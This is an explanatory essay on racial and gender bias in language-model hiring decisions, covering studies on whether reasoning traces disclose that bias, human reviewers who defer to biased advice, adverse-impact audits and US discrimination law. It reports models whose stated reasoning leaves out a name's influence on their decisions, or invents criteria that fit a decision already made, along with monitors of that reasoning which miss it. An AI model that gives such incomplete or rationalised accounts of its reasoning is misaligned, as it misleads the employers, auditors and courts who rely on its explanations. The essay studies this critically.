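In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared bias in models' reasoning with bias in their answers. They asked five small open models stereotype questions covering 11 kinds of bias, and had a larger model judge whether each reasoning trace was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every case. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. They concluded that models with biased outputs do not always have biased thoughts.

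The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers counted any wrong answer as biased, so a simple misreading of the question would lower the correlation. Correlations between two yes-or-no labels also have a ceiling when one label is more common than the other. Suppose that 10% of traces are biased and 30% of answers are wrong. Even if every biased trace led to a wrong answer, the correlation would be:

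√[(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.90)] ≈ 0.51

A correlation of 0.5 could therefore mean that biased reasoning always leads to a wrong answer, but that many wrong answers have other causes.

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) examined how models reach stereotyped answers. They tested five open models on questions about gender where the correct answer was always that one could not tell. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models more accurate and others less. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43% to 76% on one test and lowered QwQ's from 85% to 68% on another.

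Three of the researchers labelled 257 reasoning traces by hand, then trained classifiers to label about 27,000 more. Openly biased statements were one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers. Some models picked an answer that conflicted with their reasoning. Others invented context, appealed to an outside authority or ruled out an option because of its grammar. A monitor that searches only for prejudiced statements would miss these cases.

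The team also trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether it would give a stereotyped answer. Most were accurate except in the earliest layers, whether or not the model reasoned step by step. Pearman and colleagues infer that gender bias remains inside the model even when the reasoning looks better. But the classifiers were trained to predict the model's answer, so they may have detected that rather than a bias.

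### Whether models weigh qualifications differently by group

The two versions of Andre Thompson's application resemble constructed criteria, because the same income counted for one applicant and against the other. Arcuschin and colleagues give a similar pair from admissions, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a test score of 1130 as a significant hurdle for Christopher Taylor but wrote that the same score might not fully reflect Christina Taylor's potential. Researchers have to change the qualifications as well as the names to go beyond single pairs.

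Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this with freelance software developers in France. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented profiles against each of 16 project descriptions on a 10-point scale. Skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and name varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the scores for each group.

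On average, neither women nor men with Arabic names scored significantly differently from men with European names. But the model weighted some qualifications differently across these groups. Too little experience lowered the score of a man with a European name by 2.25 points, and that of a man with an Arabic name by 0.07 points less. Having no reputation on the platform lowered the score of a man with an Arabic name by an extra 0.07 points. Women lost fewer points for inexperience and more for charging too little.

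Hoffmann and colleagues call these fundamentally different evaluation criteria, which is too strong for differences this small. The experience penalty, for example, differed by only about 3%. Still, the differences helped some members of a group and harmed others.

Each group had a fairly stable set of weights, so these differences are not quite constructed criteria. To test for constructed criteria, researchers could give a model Norton and colleagues' choice between education and experience, and check whether it ranks higher whichever one the candidate with the preferred name has more of.

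### Four explanations for the silence

Models may mention race or sex indirectly, by citing an activity associated with a group, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their judge doesn't detect this. QwQ, for instance, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. In follow-up tests on four other models, Spanish generally helped more than French or German, which suggests that the language may partly be a proxy for ethnicity. These tests used only 200 pairs each, and none of the effects held under the stricter analysis.

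Missed mentions of race or gender probably do not explain most cases in which the judge found none. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared their judge with two human readers on 100 cases, it agreed with them 84% of the time, and its errors were more often mentions that the readers did not see. When only the name is changed, the two résumés list the same languages and activities, so these cannot explain why the decisions differ. Vague phrases such as "cultural fit" could still refer indirectly to race or gender. To test this, researchers could remove names and pronouns from the traces and ask people to guess each applicant's group, using only pairs that received the same decision because the decision itself could reveal the group. If people guessed better than chance, the traces would contain indirect clues that the judge might be missing.

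Training may also discourage models from mentioning race, whether or not it changes their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training overcorrected and made models favour women and minorities, but they say they have no direct evidence for this. That would explain the direction of the bias, but not why the models leave race out of their reasoning. The bake sale result is more relevant to this omission, because the GPT models became cautious when a question mentioned wealth but attributed their caution to ambiguity.

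Pearman and colleagues found openly biased statements only in answers to the newest of their four tests, which they say was released after the models' training data was collected. They suggest that the models had learned to suppress such statements on familiar questions. But the newest test also covers different subject matter, which could explain the difference. A stronger experiment would train copies of an open model with and without examples that discourage talk of race. If the copies had equal selection gaps but mentioned race at different rates, the training would explain why models leave race out of their reasoning.

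Another explanation is that the model's decision is already fixed and the reasoning is written to fit it, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people come up with plausible reasons afterwards. Researchers could test this by taking the reasoning written for Keisha Robinson, removing the verdict, changing the name and pronouns, and placing it under Anne Schmidt's application. The written reasoning would have had little effect if the model's decision still depended on the name at the top, but it would have mattered if the decision followed the borrowed reasoning.

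Rajwal and colleagues ran a similar test with stereotype questions. The models gave less biased answers when unbiased reasoning was inserted into the prompt, and more biased answers when biased reasoning was inserted. This is evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. But the inserted reasoning may nearly state the answer, in which case the model would only have to copy it.

The name could also influence how the model rates the applicant's qualifications. Its reasoning might then accurately include the high rating it gave the experience but omit the name's effect on that rating. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Such reasoning would still mislead an employer who wanted to know whether race affected the decision.

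Evidence on this explanation is mixed. The differing weights that Hoffmann and colleagues found support it, but they are small. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which gender bias hardly changed when the researchers modified the résumés' content. The bias would probably have changed more if it depended on how a model interprets particular qualifications.

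Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that an applicant's name can change a model's judgement without much changing how the model describes the applicant. They varied the name, title and pronouns in 300 résumés separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". With the descriptive words held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised salary estimates in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters. The name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect on how many warm or assertive adjectives the models used in their recommendations. But the models estimated salaries and wrote recommendations in separate requests, so the recommendations were not explanations of the salaries.

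The study of John and Jennifer did not control the ratings. A more direct test would have a model rate each qualification under both names, then give it the same ratings for both and ask for a decision. If the selection gap disappeared, the name had probably affected the decision through the ratings. If the gap remained, the name must also have influenced the decision in some other way.

Researchers could also adapt Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment on choosing criteria in advance. Before seeing any application, a model would read the job advertisement and write down how much each qualification should count. In a comparison run, it would write an equally long list of criteria for an unrelated job, to check whether writing any criteria first makes it more careful. If the gap between groups narrowed only with the relevant criteria, that would suggest the model had been adjusting the importance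 of qualifications to suit the applicant.

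## What reviewers, auditors and courts can learn from stated reasons

Researchers can change the name on an application and run a model again. A recruiter, auditor or judge may see only one explanation for each decision, or none, and usually has to assess decisions about real applicants, who differ in more than their names.

### Reviewing a model's advice

Employers often have a person check a model's recommendations before rejecting anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this removes the model's bias by having 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations, from construction manager to housekeeper.

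In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three men to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth had experience in a different occupation, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. The résumés indicated race through names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union.

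Participants made their first choices without advice. In the other three rounds, they saw recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias matched the average preference of three real text-matching models, though some participants saw the bias reversed.

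The table shows how often participants gave white candidates two of the three places.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 49% | 41% |
| **Balanced** | 49% | 54% |
| **Moderately favouring white men** | 75% | 70% |
| **Strongly favouring white men** | 90% | 85% |
| **Moderately favouring the other group** | 25% | 23% |
| **Strongly favouring the other group** | 9% | 14% |

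People followed the bias in both directions. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the simulated model's preferences almost exactly.

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified men, so each group always got at least one place. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that participants rejected nearly everyone in the other group. At 90%, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and a candidate from the other group about 55%. Without advice, the chance was about 75% for both.

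The experiment also made the advice easy to follow, because the qualified candidates were about equally good and participants could accept a recommendation without passing over a better candidate. Reviewers might resist more when the model recommends a weaker candidate. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* calls the participants recruiters, but the researchers hired them through a general research website, and many had little hiring experience.

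Participants saw résumés and recommendations, but the paper doesn't mention any reasons given with the recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether a reasoning trace would have made people more sceptical or more trusting. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence from other tasks that explanations only sometimes reduce people's reliance on bad advice. They also cite a hiring experiment in which people relied less on a model's advice once they noticed its bias, but a trace that never mentions race would give people little help in noticing racial bias.

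After the exercise, participants rated how important the recommendations had been to their decisions, but these ratings also did not reliably show how much the advice had influenced them. Among those who answered "not important", strongly biased advice that fitted racial stereotypes changed choices by only about 4 percentage points on average, while strongly biased advice that contradicted stereotypes changed them by about 49 points. This comparison was exploratory, and a single rating covered several rounds, so someone might have followed the advice in one round and still considered it unimportant overall. Even so, an employer could not safely assume that reviewers who said they had ignored the model had done so.

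Taking an Implicit Association Test before the exercise seemed to make some choices about 13 points less stereotypical. The evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and people's test scores did not predict their choices.

### Counting outcomes job by job

A bias that is invisible in one decision may show up across many. Few laws require companies to look for it in hiring software, according to Brookings. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is an exception. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the impact ratio:

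impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. This calculation does not use stated reasons, so a model cannot hide a disparity by leaving race out of its explanations. But the result depends heavily on which decisions the auditor counts together.

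*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The Stanford-led team got the data from pymetrics, a company whose tools screened all the applicants.

These tools scored applicants on their results in online games and were not language models. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The program then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

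| Group | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Jobs with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| **Hispanic** | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| **Asian** | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| **Black** | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

All the pooled ratios are well above 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each job separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 jobs with enough data, after correcting for testing many jobs at once. Without that correction, the figure would be 17.6%. About 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' went to jobs with adverse impact against their own group.

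Pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for a warehouse job, and another 1,000 of each apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 50% of white applicants for each job, but 60% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 38% for the finance job. In finance, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.76, which indicates adverse impact. When the two jobs are pooled, the tool recommends 49% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.98.

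Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. If a tool recommends both groups at the same rate in every job, but one group applies mostly for jobs where the tool recommends few people, that group will have a lower overall recommendation rate.

New York's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say its worked example appears to merge all the data. An audit that merges data this way could miss the problems they found. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

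Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race. The researchers expect their count of affected jobs and applications to be too low, because they had to leave out jobs where too few applicants had reported their race. The ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race performed differently from those who did not.

### Adverse impact without a name effect

The pymetrics programs scored how people played the games, so a test that swapped applicants' names would have shown no selection gap, even for jobs with clear adverse impact. The disparities might reflect differences in who applied, how people from each group played the games, or which employees the company used to train the program. The researchers also had no data on whether the games identified people who would do the job well.

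Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, describes these as jobs where the AI system "discriminated", which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. According to the paper, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not necessarily mean that an employer broke the law.

An audit of outcomes can also miss an effect that a name swap would detect. Suppose a language model accepts 50% of résumés under white names and 45% of the same résumés under Black names. The name affects its decisions, but the impact ratio is 0.9. If Black applicants in the real pool had stronger résumés, the audit might find no difference.

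### Showing that a reason is a pretext

A court has to decide whether an employer discriminated against a particular person. Under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, a worker who alleges unequal treatment must prove that the employer discriminated intentionally, as Justice Thomas notes in *Hittle v. City of Stockton* (2025). Employers rarely admit this, so courts often use a three-step test from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*:

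1. The worker presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, for example that the employer rejected them although they were qualified and then kept looking for applicants.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the decision.
3. The worker can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false explanation that covers up discrimination.

At the second step, the employer must state a reason but does not have to prove it was the real one. Sandra Sperino, a legal scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, argues that courts give these reasons significant weight without full proof.

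Workers usually challenge the employer's stated reason by comparing how the employer treated other people. *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard*, an article from the employment law firm Constangy, gives the example of an employer that fires someone for having a second job. The worker could show pretext by proving that the employer knew many employees outside the protected group also had second jobs and kept them on.

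Joe, the Black tester in the New York sales episode, could have pointed out that the two men who got the offer had no more experience than he did, but he knew about them only because he was part of an experiment. A real applicant seldom finds out what the employer told other candidates, and the employer can usually point to some difference between the candidates. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a Mexican American teacher's case, leaving in place a ruling that he had not shown that teachers of other races were treated better, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*.

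### A manager who believes the reason

Looking for a pretext works best when an employer knows the real reason for a decision and hides it. Krieger, who had spent years representing workers in discrimination cases, objects in *The Content of Our Categories* (1995) that many biased employers are not lying about their reasons.

The plant manager said the man had often been late and had broken safety rules, but the factory's records showed that two white employees had been late just as often. The manager angrily denied that the man's origin had made any difference, saying, "it's like I didn't even notice it." Krieger writes that to win under the existing law, she would have had to "prove that the plant manager was a racist and a liar."

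Krieger argues that courts wrongly assume "transparency of mind", meaning that people can accurately identify why they made a decision. Courts also treat discrimination as something that happens at the moment of decision, but a stereotype may already have affected what a manager noticed and remembered about each employee. The manager might then make a decision that seems fair given those memories, and sincerely give a reason that doesn't mention the employee's origin.

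A sincere but incomplete reason can fail in court if the worker can point to similar employees who were treated better. The lateness records could have undermined the manager's explanation even if he believed it, though the court might then wrongly conclude that he had lied. A subjective reason is harder to challenge. The manager also said the man was "too easy-going" to be a foreman, and time records could not show whether he judged white employees by the same standard. If a judge or jury believes such a manager, a worker with no comparisons is likely to lose.

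Krieger proposed that courts stop looking for pretext and instead ask whether group membership was a motivating factor in the decision, with different remedies for deliberate and unintentional discrimination. She also suggested that employers should have a duty to guard against biased judgement, but thought this needed more research before it could become workable rules. Such a duty might include committing to hiring criteria in advance.

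Krieger's view that unintentional bias had become the most common kind is harder to establish, because hiring experiments rarely distinguish people who are unaware of a bias from people who conceal it. The New York warehouse employer who sent the Black tester away and then hired the other two seems to fit the traditional account well.

Title VII recognises that a decision can have more than one motivating factor. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a petition to the Supreme Court over whether workers should therefore still have to disprove the employer's reason. If they did not have to, a worker could accept that the lateness was real and argue that national origin had also played a part. In October 2026, the Court declined another request to revisit the 1973 test (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). The test still stands as of December 2026, although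 federal courts disagree about whether they need to use it, according to Employment Law Worldview (2026).

### The same standard for majority groups

The Supreme Court changed how some courts applied the first step. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job at the Ohio Department of Youth Services, which gave it to a lesbian woman. The agency later demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. She sued but lost in the lower courts under a rule that required majority-group workers to provide extra "background circumstances" suggesting discrimination.

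In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. CBS News reported that courts in 20 states and the District of Columbia had still been applying it. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

The decision matters for hiring software because many language models favour women or Black candidates in name-swap tests. A white man who thinks a model rejected him because of his race or sex must still prove it, but the standard of proof is now the same for him as for anyone else.

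### A model's trace as evidence

Suppose Todd Baker, the invented applicant whom Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, were real and sued the employer. The employer could offer the model's reasoning trace as its reason for rejecting him. The trace would refer to real weaknesses in his résumé, such as an outdated format, and would date from the time of the decision. It might therefore look more reliable than a manager's later recollection, even if it left out the influence of race or sex.

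Baker would have one advantage over someone rejected by a manager, because an expert could rerun his application under another name. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar with the pymetrics tools, using stored game results to find out how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 different programs. Those programs always gave the same answer to the same input. With a language model, the expert would need to rerun the application many times under each name, using the original model version, prompt and settings.

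If the model rejected the application in 70 of 100 runs under Baker's name and in 40 of 100 under Tamika Williams's, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The expert would still have to try other names, and even then nobody could know whether a different name would have changed the original decision. The comparison would be much better than most rejected applicants can obtain, but it would be possible only if the employer or vendor had kept the necessary records.

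The comparison would show that the name affected the model, but not that the employer intended to discriminate. An employer that knew about the bias and kept using the model would be in a weaker position than one that did not know. It is much less clear how the 1973 test, which concerns human motive, should apply to an employer that sincerely trusted the trace.

Baker might instead bring a disparate-impact claim, which does not require proof of intent. Krieger explains that the worker must identify a specific employment practice and show that it significantly disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Disparate-impact claims made up less than 2% of federal employment discrimination cases in the mid-1980s, partly because most individual decisions do not involve an identifiable practice.

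A model that screens every applicant would be easier to identify as a practice than one manager's judgement. The employer could not defend the model with a persuasive trace alone, because the trace would not prove that the model's selections were related to job performance. But Baker would need evidence of unequal outcomes among real applicants, and a small name-swap gap might not produce any.

Disparate-impact claims may also become harder to bring. President Trump targeted disparate-impact liability in a 2025 executive order, and the Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could affect employment law too.
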